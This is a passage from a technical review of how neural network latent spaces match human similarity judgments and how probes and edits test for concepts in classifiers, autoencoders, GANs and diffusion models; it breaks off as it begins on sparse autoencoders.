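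Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Using one photograph of each kind, researchers showed 12,340 people three objects at a time and collected 4.7 million choices of the odd one out. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200 of them. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%, and agreement between people is only 67.22%, because many triplets, such as a ladder, a spoon and a cloud, have no obvious answer. A model's accuracy is therefore best compared with these two figures, which are about 34 percentage points apart.

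### Tidy classes in an arrangement people would not choose

Dorszewski and colleagues measured odd-one-out accuracy and the graph convexity score in six vision transformers. These were the base and large versions of ViT, which had learned from labelled images, and of BEiT and data2vec, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. For convexity, they used 100 photographs from each of 27 broad categories, such as animals and furniture, that people had sorted the THINGS objects into. The table gives their results for the last layer. The first two columns of numbers describe the pretrained models, and the others show how many points each score changed after applying a linear map fitted to human judgments or after fine-tuning on image labels.

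| Model | Convexity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Map: accuracy | Map: convexity | Fine-tuning: convexity | Fine-tuning: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5 | 34.7 | +15.4 | +1.7 | +16.0 | +6.6 |
| ViT large | 58.7 | 34.5 | +13.8 | −1.3 | +9.6 | +10.0 |
| BEiT base | 20.5 | 37.0 | +13.1 | +5.0 | +44.3 | +1.3 |
| BEiT large | 20.2 | 37.0 | +12.4 | +4.0 | +51.5 | −0.7 |
| data2vec base | 40.2 | 41.2 | +13.6 | +3.6 | +26.1 | −7.4 |
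| data2vec large | 57.7 | 41.8 | +13.6 | +5.7 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| Average | 42.3 | 37.7 | +13.7 | +3.1 | +26.9 | +0.6 |

ViT base is the clearest case of a latent space that groups broad categories well but whose distances don't match the similarities people see. Its broad categories have a convexity of 56.5%, compared with about 4% expected from random labels. Its odd-one-out accuracy is only 4% of the way from guessing to human agreement.

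The two scores can differ this much because they mostly concern different pairs of objects. If the 27 categories were equally large, about 89% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories. The choice in those triplets depends on which categories are close to each other. Moving two compact categories to opposite ends of the space would change the choice without affecting the convexity of either category. Training on labels also does little to keep related classes together. In full neural collapse, where every pair of classes ends up equally far apart, accuracy on triplets from three classes would be no better than guessing.

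Fine-tuning raised convexity in all six models, but accuracy rose by 6.6 and 10.0 points in the ViT models and fell by about 7 points in the data2vec models, leaving the average change close to zero. Making the classes more convex therefore doesn't reliably bring the distances closer to human judgments. Six models of three kinds are too few to say why the effects differed.

### The middle layers fit best

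Accuracy was usually highest near the middle of a network. The results for BEiT large are typical of the models that learned without labels:

| BEiT large | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained: accuracy (%) | 36.6 | 44.5 | 37.0 |
| Pretrained: convexity (%) | 10.6 | 48.8 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned: accuracy (%) | 36.8 | 47.4 | 36.3 |
| Fine-tuned: convexity (%) | 10.4 | 56.4 | 71.7 |

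In the pretrained model, convexity and accuracy both rise and then fall across the layers. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that the later layers have to rebuild the hidden parts of the picture, so their vectors become more like those of the early layers again. In the fine-tuned model, convexity keeps rising towards the last layer, where the model has to tell the classes apart, while accuracy drops by 11 points.

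Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.91 in the first half of the layers. In the second half it was 0.4 for pretrained models and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones. The 0.91 is weak evidence of any deeper link between the scores, because both start low and rise with depth, and any two quantities that do so will correlate strongly. The negative correlation is more informative because it shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions as training on labels sharpens the classes.

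Which layer's distances best match people's judgments depends on the kind of network. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found the best match with human behaviour in the final layer of every convolutional network it tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on pairs of images and text. A study that measures only the last layer may therefore miss the best match. *MAME*, which uses images that differ physically but look the same to people, reports that the high-level features of image networks match human perception while the low-level ones seem not to.

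### What a fitted linear map proves

The map in the Dorszewski experiment replaces every latent vector x with Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b a fixed vector. For a triplet i, j, k, the probability that the transformed vectors assign to the pair {i, j} being the most alike is

p(i, j) = exp(Z_ij) / [exp(Z_ij) + exp(Z_ik) + exp(Z_jk)],

where Z_ij is the dot product of the two transformed vectors. The fit chooses W and b to make the pairs that people left together as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in W. The network itself stays as it was.

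In the lizard example, a suitable map multiplies the first coordinate by 4. The vectors become (4, 3) for the lizard, (12, 0) for the dog and (0, 3) for the leaf. The lizard's cosine similarity is now 0.8 with the dog and 0.6 with the leaf, so the leaf is the odd one out, as it is for people. The first coordinate already contained the information about animals, so the map added none. Before the map was applied, the second coordinate influenced the angles so much that it determined the odd one out.

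The average gain of 13.7 points supports the same interpretation of the real models. Their last layers contained much of the information people use to judge similarity, and a linear map could recover it, but the raw distances did not reflect it. For ViT base, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.1%, which is about halfway between guessing and the level of human agreement. A poor match between raw distances and human judgments is therefore not evidence that a network lacks the concepts behind those judgments.

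A successful fit doesn't show that the network uses the rescaled distances for anything, because the map is separate from the network and researchers add it afterwards. With 768 latent dimensions, W also has 589,824 adjustable entries. If there were no more than 768 photographs and their vectors were linearly independent, some W could give them any similarities at all, including random ones, so a perfect fit would mean nothing. The 1,854 photographs in THINGS are too many for W to match every possible set of similarities, but W is still very flexible. A good test would use objects left out of the fit and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

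It is doubtful that a better match also makes the regions more convex. An invertible linear map cannot change whether a region is convex in the ordinary sense, so any change in the graph score comes from points gaining new neighbours. In the last layer of the pretrained models, the score rose by 3.1 points on average, though it fell in one model. In the middle layer, it rose by only 0.4 points, with three models up, two down and one unchanged, although accuracy rose by 9.7 points. In the last layer of the fine-tuned models, the score fell by 2.5 points. These results look like a small effect that depends on the layer and the training, though Dorszewski and colleagues take the gains in pretrained models as a sign of a causal relation.

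### Retraining a network on human similarity

A more ambitious approach changes the network so that its raw distances fit human judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in the version of their paper that *Nature* published, did this with a method called AligNet. Even 4.7 million human responses cover too few images to retrain a large vision model, so they used a second model to produce more:

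1. Take a large image encoder, the teacher, and fit a linear map to the THINGS responses. The fit matches estimated probabilities for each choice, so that the teacher also reproduces how unsure people are.
2. Run the teacher on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet and group their transformed vectors into 500 clusters.
3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the probabilities the teacher gives to the three pairs.
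4. Retrain other vision models, the students, until their own similarities give nearly the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher reached 61.7% accuracy on THINGS, where Muttenthaler and colleagues put the highest accuracy possible, given human disagreement, at 66.67%. To test the students on new judgments, they collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people, with three kinds of triplet: three broadly different things, three things from one category, and two things from one class with a third from another. The last kind tests whether a model captures the boundary of a class.

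| Triplets | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) | Agreement between people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Things from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Before retraining, models that had learned from class labels did very well at class boundaries, but one of them, a ViT, was close to chance when comparing broadly different things. Dorszewski and colleagues also found well-separated classes with unhelpful distances between them. The ViT placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds before retraining, and near other animals afterwards.

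A model can score above the agreement between people without judging similarity better than people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated the human figure by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer among the others, and they scored the models against the majority answer itself. If 62% of people choose the most popular answer, a typical person matches it 62% of the time, while a model could match it every time.

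After retraining, the models' uncertainty also more closely tracked people's response times. A model's uncertainty about a triplet is high when the three pairwise similarities are nearly equal, and people tend to respond slowly when they are unsure. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

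Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether better distances help classifiers learn from a single labelled example per class. Across four models and ten image collections, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. This fits the prediction that learners can generalise from few examples when similar things lie close together. But the retrained models were trained to have this arrangement, so their success doesn't show whether ordinary training produces it, and the original models mostly lacked it.

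### Which properties make things similar

A single accuracy or correlation cannot show why two things count as alike. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind choices in the odd-one-out task. They treated VGG-16, an older image classifier, like a participant. Using 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, they computed its choices for 20 million triplets from its second-to-last layer.

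They then fitted a much smaller space to these choices and another to the human choices. Each object gets a list of weights, and the higher the dot product of two objects' lists, the more likely the two are to be grouped together when shown with a third. Weights cannot be negative, and a sparsity constraint pushes most of them to zero. This left 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Without the two constraints the axes would be arbitrary, because rotating all the lists together would not change the dot products or the predicted choices.

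Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to name. People who saw the highest-scoring photographs suggested labels such as "green", "round" and "food". Two raters sorted the dimensions from both people and the network into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from the network. The dimensions from people were mainly semantic, such as being an animal, while the network had far more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also favoured visual properties, including CLIP, which learns from images with captions and had a smaller bias.

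The dimensions' names were less reliable than standard checks suggested. Heat maps highlighted the relevant parts of the pictures, and images generated to maximise a dimension showed the expected property. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's "animal" dimension with the human one, they found that some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high. A dimension for stringy things also included thin, curved objects that people wouldn't call string. A dimension is most likely to look like a familiar concept in its highest-scoring photographs, so a label based on those alone can hide many exceptions.

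The similarity matrices for VGG-16 and for people had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and the match gradually weakened for the others. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice on different grounds, so similarity scores can agree without a shared concept.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to language models, one of which also accepted images. They derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million odd-one-out answers and could interpret most of them. Because the answers came from prompting the models, the dimensions describe the models' similarity judgments. They are not evidence about distances at any particular layer, since a model could answer well even if the raw distances in its latent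 space were a poor guide to similarity.

### Separation without human judgments

Some studies compare distances with an order of similarity that the researchers assume. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) measured distances between concepts in two image classifiers and two language models. In both classifiers, cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. Few people would dispute that order, but a random arrangement of three concepts has a one-in-three chance of producing it.

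For the language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, they divided the average distance between two sets of 100 sentences by the average distance within a set. A ratio of 1 means no separation by this measure. With cosine distances, the results were:

| Sentences | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
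| Hate speech and other political tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that concepts are less separated in latent space when people find them harder to distinguish. The results for tweets fit this conclusion, but in BERT the two branches of computer science were slightly further apart than computer science and Shakespeare. The study collected no human judgments of similarity, so the ranking of how hard the concepts are to distinguish is the researchers' own.

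A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a distinction is missing. BERT-large has 1,024 latent dimensions. Suppose that within each class they all vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that two classes differ only on the first dimension, where their averages are −2.5 and 2.5. The cosine ratio would be 1.012, as it was for the tweets, but a cut at zero on that dimension would classify 99.4% of cases correctly. Overall distance combines all the dimensions, so 1,023 irrelevant ones can hide one that separates the classes almost perfectly. Ponde and colleagues note that poor separation doesn't make classification impossible. A linear probe would be the natural next test.

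### Is similarity a distance?

All these comparisons assume that human similarity behaves like a distance, or at least that each pair has a fixed similarity score. Amos Tversky disputed this in *Features of Similarity* (1977). The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China, rather than the reverse. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so two things that are both close to a third cannot be very far apart. Tversky pointed out that Jamaica is like Cuba, because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was like the Soviet Union, because of its politics, yet Jamaica and the Soviet Union were hardly alike.

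He also showed that similarity depends on which other items are being compared. When people chose the country most like Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, more chose Sweden than Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, many more chose Hungary than Sweden. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so including both made the political division salient, while including Norway with Sweden drew attention to geography.

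Symmetric distances could explain part of the asymmetry. Suppose North Korea has one close neighbour in the space, China, while China has four equally close ones, including North Korea. People asked to name the country most like North Korea will usually say China, but only about a quarter of those asked about China will say North Korea. This explanation works for questions with several possible answers, but less well for Tversky's own comparison, in which people chose between two sentences about the same pair.

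The effect of context is harder to reconcile with a fixed set of latent vectors. If each country's chance of being chosen depends only on its own similarity to Austria, replacing Poland with Norway can make people choose both Sweden and Hungary less often, but it cannot reverse which of the two they choose more. Defenders of conceptual spaces can answer that context changes the weights of the dimensions, so politics counts for more in one case and geography in the other. This answer is testable only if they set the weights beforehand, as with the choice of relevant domains.

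The odd-one-out task mostly avoids the problems of context and asymmetry without solving them. In each triplet, the third picture affects which shared property of the other two stands out. Mahner and colleagues define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, averaged over many third objects. This average is symmetric by definition, so it cannot reveal any asymmetry in people's judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context. High accuracy on THINGS is therefore evidence that a network matches human similarity averaged over contexts, but the network could still fail to predict how people's judgments change with context.

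### Agreement for the wrong reason

Another objection is that even if similarity can be measured, it may be unclear what a match means. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović and colleagues warn that two systems can have closely matching similarity matrices while responding to different features, when those features are correlated in the test images.

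A test set might contain photographs of a dog and a horse on grass, and of a hammer and a saw on a white table. Someone who sorts by category would judge the two animals alike and the two tools alike. A network that records only the background colour would produce the same similarity matrix, so the correlation between the two matrices would be 1. Adding thousands of photographs with the usual backgrounds would not expose the difference, but adding one of a dog on a white table would, because the network would place it with the tools.

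The lizards among plants and the cages on the "animal" dimension suggest that this is a practical danger. Researchers can reduce it by choosing images that separate the competing explanations. Mahner and colleagues changed colour, shape and background one at a time and found that the expected dimensions largely responded. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a model retrained on human judgments with a similar one that had not learned from them and relied more on superficial style. When they showed people cases in which the two models disagreed, every participant agreed with the retrained model more often than with the other. Such cases are far more informative than random triplets, because a model that uses style and one that uses categories would give the same answer on many random triplets.

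## What do probes and edits show about autoencoders and generative models?

With a decoder, researchers can try to separate a concept from its usual context, such as a dog from its background. They use a probe to test whether the latent vectors contain the concept in a form the probe can extract. They then edit the vectors and look at what the decoder produces, which tests whether the output depends on what they changed. They need further measurements to show that they changed only one concept.

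### What a powerful probe can learn by itself

A linear probe's success is evidence about how the vectors are arranged. A deep probe is itself a neural network and can work out a concept that has no simple form in the vectors, such as size in the twisted code. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. At the extreme, an ordinary image classifier is effectively a very deep probe on raw pixels, and its success doesn't show that pixels have a conceptual structure.

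*Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared probes of different depths on simulated data. Each dataset had 5,000 vectors of 64 numbers and ten labels, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time if the labels were equally common. A linear probe made no errors on the easiest dataset. On a harder one, it was right only 11.0% of the time, while a five-layer probe was right 43.9% of the time. The harder dataset therefore contained information about the labels, but not in linear form, and the deep probe's score is not evidence of a simple geometry.

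Every probe stayed close to chance on the third dataset. Alafrange and colleagues call its vectors uninformative, but they also say that the labels in this group of datasets range from linear functions of the vectors to nonlinear functions with interactions. If the third dataset's labels were nonlinear with interactions, the vectors did contain the information and even the deepest probe failed to detect it. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

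They also probed vectors computed from heart recordings and scans. Every probe for pulmonary hypertension was highly accurate, because few of the people had the condition and answering "no" every time would nearly always be right. The baseline accuracy for a rare concept is the share of examples with the most common label, which can be far above 50%.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the concept. The probe's main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They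 defined selectivity as accuracy on the main task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The probe's 97.3% accuracy with that layer is poor evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech, because the probe could learn an arbitrary assignment nearly as well. Selectivity can also change a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer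 because word identity is easier to read there.

One weakness of the method is that control accuracy, the probe's accuracy on the random tags, depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. If a vector clearly identifies its word, the random tags are easy to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself for the tag. It scored 94.3% on the real tags and 74.5% on the random ones. That gap would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. Low selectivity therefore does not settle whether the vectors encode the concept, a conclusion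 also reached by *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

The control has to be adapted for images because photographs, unlike words, don't recur. A probe can memorise a word's random tag in one sentence and apply it in another. But if every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs better than chance, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. For the squares, researchers could instead divide the range of sizes and brightnesses into 100 cells, give each cell a random label and test the probe on new squares from the same cells. A probe that learned these labels could learn a region of almost any shape, so its success with "large and bright" would be weak evidence about the code.

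Researchers can find a concept direction without training a probe by averaging the vectors of examples with the concept and subtracting the average of those without it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions. It divides the difference between a direction's score and each control's average by the spread of that control's scores. For example, a score of 0.60 is ten standard deviations above a control average of 0.50 if the control scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, but only one if the standard deviation is 0.10.

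### Does the classifier respond to the direction?

In 2017, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which combines a probe with the effect of a very small edit. To find out whether an image classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect images of stripes and a set of random images.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates their latent vectors at one layer. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector.
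3. For each photograph x of a zebra, compute ∇h(f(x))·v, where f(x) is its latent vector and h gives the "zebra" score from that vector. The result is positive if a tiny step along v raises the score.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive.
5. Repeat with random images in place of the stripes, to see what scores arbitrary directions get.

TCAV tests whether a model uses a concept as well as whether the concept is present, but only for the direction that the researcher fitted. The earlier classifier sorts squares by brightness alone, with h(z) = z₂. Suppose the example images of large squares are also brighter than the random images, so that the fitted vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Moving along this vector raises h at a rate of 0.6 for every square, so the TCAV score for size is 100%, although the classifier ignores size. Comparison with random images would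 not expose the mistake, because the fitted direction differs from an arbitrary one. Matching the brightness of the example and random images would prevent this mistake.

### Clusters in an autoencoder for simple shapes

A latent traversal follows a single line through an autoencoder's latent space, while generative scanning decodes a grid of points to map which kinds of image appear where. With 11 steps along each coordinate, a scan of two coordinates requires 121 images, but a scan of six would require almost 1.8 million, so people scan only a few coordinates at a time. Density clustering avoids the empty parts of the space by looking for regions where the vectors of real images are close together. It doesn't use labels, but decoding the centre of each cluster shows what the cluster contains.

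In a June 2026 paper, Dolgikh and Sliusarenko applied this method to small pictures of seven types: circles, triangles and horizontal stripes, each in red or blue, and blue vertical stripes. Their autoencoder had six latent coordinates and a penalty that left about three of them active for a typical picture. They grouped the pictures by which three coordinates were most active, then looked for clusters within the largest groups. More than 90% of the pictures in a cluster shared both shape and colour. One type could occupy many clusters, so they then merged clusters. They decoded each cluster's centre, rescaled the shape to a standard size and compared the result with the prototypes found so far. If the pixels differed by less than a fixed threshold, the cluster joined that prototype; otherwise it started a new one. This produced seven concepts, which matched the seven types.

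The match partly reflects the researchers' choices. They ignored size by rescaling the shapes and kept colour by comparing coloured pixels. With other choices, the same clusters could have produced separate concepts for small and large circles, or a single concept for circles of both colours. The published list has 58 entries but only 51 different clusters. Four clusters appear under both "red triangle" and "red horizontal stripe", two under both kinds of triangle, and one under both kinds of circle. These repeats may be printing errors, but if they are not, the final concepts overlap.

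The study used only models that had trained successfully, and the position and number of clusters varied between models. It supports only the modest conclusion that an autoencoder can keep visually distinct kinds of picture in separate dense regions. Such simple shapes already have very different pixels, so clustering the raw pictures would be a necessary comparison. Dolgikh and Sliusarenko also estimate, by counting combinations of neurons, that about 25 latent neurons could model every English noun for a concrete object. The experiment offers no evidence that a network would learn to use the neurons this way.

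### The direction that reads a concept may not be the one that edits it

Dinnage and Kleineberg (2025), in *Generative AI extracts ecological meaning from the complex three dimensional shapes of bird bills*, trained a decoder on more varied shapes, using scans of the bills of 2,020 bird species. Training also gave each bill a vector of 64 numbers. They used measurements of real bills to calculate elongation (length divided by the average of width and depth), then fitted a linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers. The regression's weights gave them a direction to move along in the latent space. They did the same for broadness (width divided by depth).

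From each of ten random starting points, moving along the first direction made the bill longer relative to its girth, and moving along the second made it broader. Dinnage and Kleineberg concluded from the pictures that the directions did not appear to mix in other features. Choosing the starting points at random is a strength because it avoided selecting bills on which the edit worked. However, they could have tested their conclusion by measuring the decoded bills, since a change in broadness along the elongation direction would show up in the width and depth.

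Editing a code along a probe's regression weights can change other properties even when the regression is perfect. Suppose a code for the squares has z₁ = s + b and z₂ = b, where s is size and b is brightness. Size equals z₁ − z₂, so the probe's weights are (1, −1) and its predictions are exact. But adding (1, −1) to a code raises s by 2 and lowers b by 1, so the square grows and dims. The probe needs the −1 to cancel the brightness in z₁, but adding −1 to z₂ lowers the brightness itself. The edit that changes size alone is (1, 0). Researchers therefore have to test an editing direction by measuring its effect on the outputs, even if it works well as a probe.

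### From single units to directions in image generators

Anything visible in a generated picture must be present in some form in the layers that produced it, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked in *GAN Dissection* how, rather than whether, a generative adversarial network encodes objects. They studied generators trained on scenes such as churches and living rooms. A middle layer has 512 units, each with a small map of numbers covering the picture. They enlarged a unit's map, marked where it exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the area that a separate network labelled as, for example, "table". The score was the overlap divided by the combined area. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many colours, materials and viewpoints. This is a real but loose match, since about half of each area would overlap if the two were the same size.

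They then intervened. Setting a group of units to zero removes its contribution, and setting it to a high value at one place inserts it there. The average causal effect is

E[area of the object after insertion] − E[area of the object after removal].

Turning off 20 units chosen for their effect on people erased most of the people from pictures of conference rooms, and turning off other groups of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared when their units were turned off. Bau and colleagues suspect this is because a conference room nearly always has chairs. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, in a style that suited each one, but not to the sky or trees. Later layers can therefore suppress an edit, so a failed edit doesn't show that the units have nothing to do with doors.

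In the study's best control, turning off 20 units that people had linked to visual faults improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The improvement therefore depended on the choice of units.

A year later, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) moved from units in the middle of a generator to directions in its input space. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, describe the fuller version of the method. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses with a classifier trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a flat boundary between them in the latent space. If n is the unit vector at right angles to the boundary, the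 edit is

z′ = z + αn,

where α sets its strength. In an early face generator called Progressive GAN, every boundary sorted more than 95% of held-out extreme faces correctly, but the guarantee for the remaining 480,000 faces was only "over 75%". A direction that separates toddlers from pensioners may do much less well among people of 40 and 50. Strong edits also changed more than the attribute, and at large values of α the face no longer looked like the same person.

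GANSpace (Härkönen and colleagues, 2020) found directions without attribute labels. It applied principal component analysis to a generator's internal vectors, and people then looked at edits along the main components and named those they recognised, so the meaning came entirely from the viewer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) returned to individual numbers, this time the style channels of the face generator StyleGAN2, and found many that each controlled one local visual attribute. It also introduced a score for an edit's side effects, called Attribute Dependency, and reported fewer side effects than with earlier methods. By then it was clear that edits could change a chosen attribute, and research had turned to what else they changed.

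### Depth in a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Since the same network runs at every step, researchers have to choose which step to probe or edit as well as which layer. In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed editing the bottleneck, the layer where the network's maps are smallest, and called its vectors h-space. They reported that the same shift in h-space had a similar effect on different images.

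Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, combined a probe with an edit in Stable Diffusion, which had learned from flat images without depth labels. They generated images in 15 steps, then used one network to outline the most eye-catching object in each finished image and another to estimate depth. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from Stable Diffusion's vectors at each step, using 246 images for training and 371 for testing. In the table of results, the Dice score for the outline is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, divided by the sum of those areas. Higher Dice scores and lower depth errors are better.

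| Vectors | Outline (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights, step 15 | at most 0.30 | at least 0.95 |
| Image decoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image decoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The network with random weights rules out the architecture alone as the explanation. The results at step 5 are the most striking because the picture still looks extremely noisy to a person. The image decoder contained little linear information about the layout at that step, so the diffusion network must have made that information available.

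To test whether the network used this information, Chen and colleagues shifted an object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction in a 512-pixel-wide image. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. During the first five steps, they adjusted the network's vectors until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the remaining steps run as usual. Over 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures, whose objects already overlapped the shifted outline. For depth, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

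This is strong evidence that the model uses the position information, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. The evidence would be stronger if an equally large edit guided by a probe trained on random labels failed to move it there. The scores don't show whether the object kept its colour and shape. Late in the process, when the probes were most accurate, editing the vectors that carried the position could no longer move objects effectively.

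### An age edit that adds glasses

Shen and colleagues found that moving a face along the age direction often added glasses as well as making the person older. This could happen for three reasons. The generator may have learned that age and glasses go together, because older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs. The latent space may be entangled, so that no straight edit changes age alone. Or a direction that changes only age may exist, but the fitted one points partly towards glasses because the old faces used to fit it wore them more often.

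Shen and colleagues compared the correlation between age and glasses in real photographs, the same correlation in generated faces, and the cosine of the angle between the two latent directions. In Progressive GAN, all three were similar. This agreement doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because it follows from their model. In that model, each attribute score is proportional to a weighted sum of the latent numbers, which are drawn from a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. If a and g are the unit vectors for age and glasses, the correlation between the two scores across generated faces is exactly the cosine, a·g. So if the correlation in the photographs is 0.4 and a generator of this kind reproduces it, the cosine between its directions must also be 0.4.

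Such a cosine doesn't make separate control impossible either. With a·g = 0.4, a step along a raises the age score by 1 and the glasses score by 0.4. Shen and colleagues' correction subtracts the shared part and moves along

a − (a·g)g = a − 0.4g.

This raises age by 0.84 and leaves glasses unchanged, so a step 1.19 times as long gives the full change in age. In this linear model, the correction works unless the two directions are parallel.

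To distinguish between the explanations, researchers can fit an age direction to a set of faces in which glasses are equally common among the old and the young, then measure the change in glasses for a fixed change in age. If glasses still appear, the next step is to train a new generator on photographs balanced in the same way and repeat the test.

| Balanced faces, original generator | Balanced faces, new generator | Best explanation |
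|---|---|---|
| No added glasses | (not needed) | The first direction was poorly fitted |
| Added glasses | No added glasses | Correlated photographs entangled the latent space |
| Added glasses | Added glasses | The entanglement has another source, such as the architecture |

The published results differ between the two latent spaces of the face generator StyleGAN. In the input space, the correction removed the glasses from the age edit in the example shown, which suggests that the first direction was at fault. In the second space, which a small network computes from the input, the directions for different attributes were almost at right angles. The correction had almost nothing to subtract there, yet strong age edits still added glasses, so a cosine near zero does not guarantee an edit without side effects. Shen and colleagues suggest that a linear boundary may not be very accurate in this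 space, and a balanced refit could help check this.

The classifier that measures the attributes may cause some of an edit's apparent side effects. When Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces and scored them again, the age edit in Progressive GAN barely changed the glasses score, but the glasses edit raised the age score a lot. The cosine between the two edit directions is the same whichever edit is made, so it doesn't readily explain this difference. The classifier may have learned from its training photographs to treat glasses as a sign of age. Researchers could test this by scoring photographs of the same people with and without glasses. If the age score rises when the glasses go on, part of the apparent side effect comes from the classifier.

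### Pictures chosen by eye

Published traversals usually show a few faces and a few directions, and readers cannot tell how many others the researchers examined. Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it. For one unit in a living-room generator, people who saw the 20 pictures with the strongest responses named it "sofa". Bau and colleagues' automatic comparison, which used 1,000 pictures, labelled the same unit "ceiling" because it also responded to many ceilings outside the top 20. At least half of the people's labels agreed on a name for 201 of the 512 units in that layer. Readers shown only the ten best units would not know that the other 311 lacked this agreement.

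Searching many directions can also produce meaningful-looking edits by chance. If an arbitrary direction had a 2% chance of looking meaningful to a viewer, a search through 512 directions would turn up about ten. Researchers can avoid selecting only these successes by choosing the starting images, directions and step sizes before decoding anything, and by reporting the edits that failed.

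## Are concepts directions, bounded regions or curved surfaces?

Most of the edits in the previous section moved latent vectors along straight lines, which treats a concept as a direction. The theory of conceptual spaces treats a concept as a bounded region, and some concepts in language models seem to form a ring. A method designed to find one of these shapes can miss or distort the others.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

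The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network builds its latent vectors by adding up a few concept directions from a very large stock. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it formally. Each latent vector a, with d numbers, is a weighted sum of unit-length directions from a dictionary,

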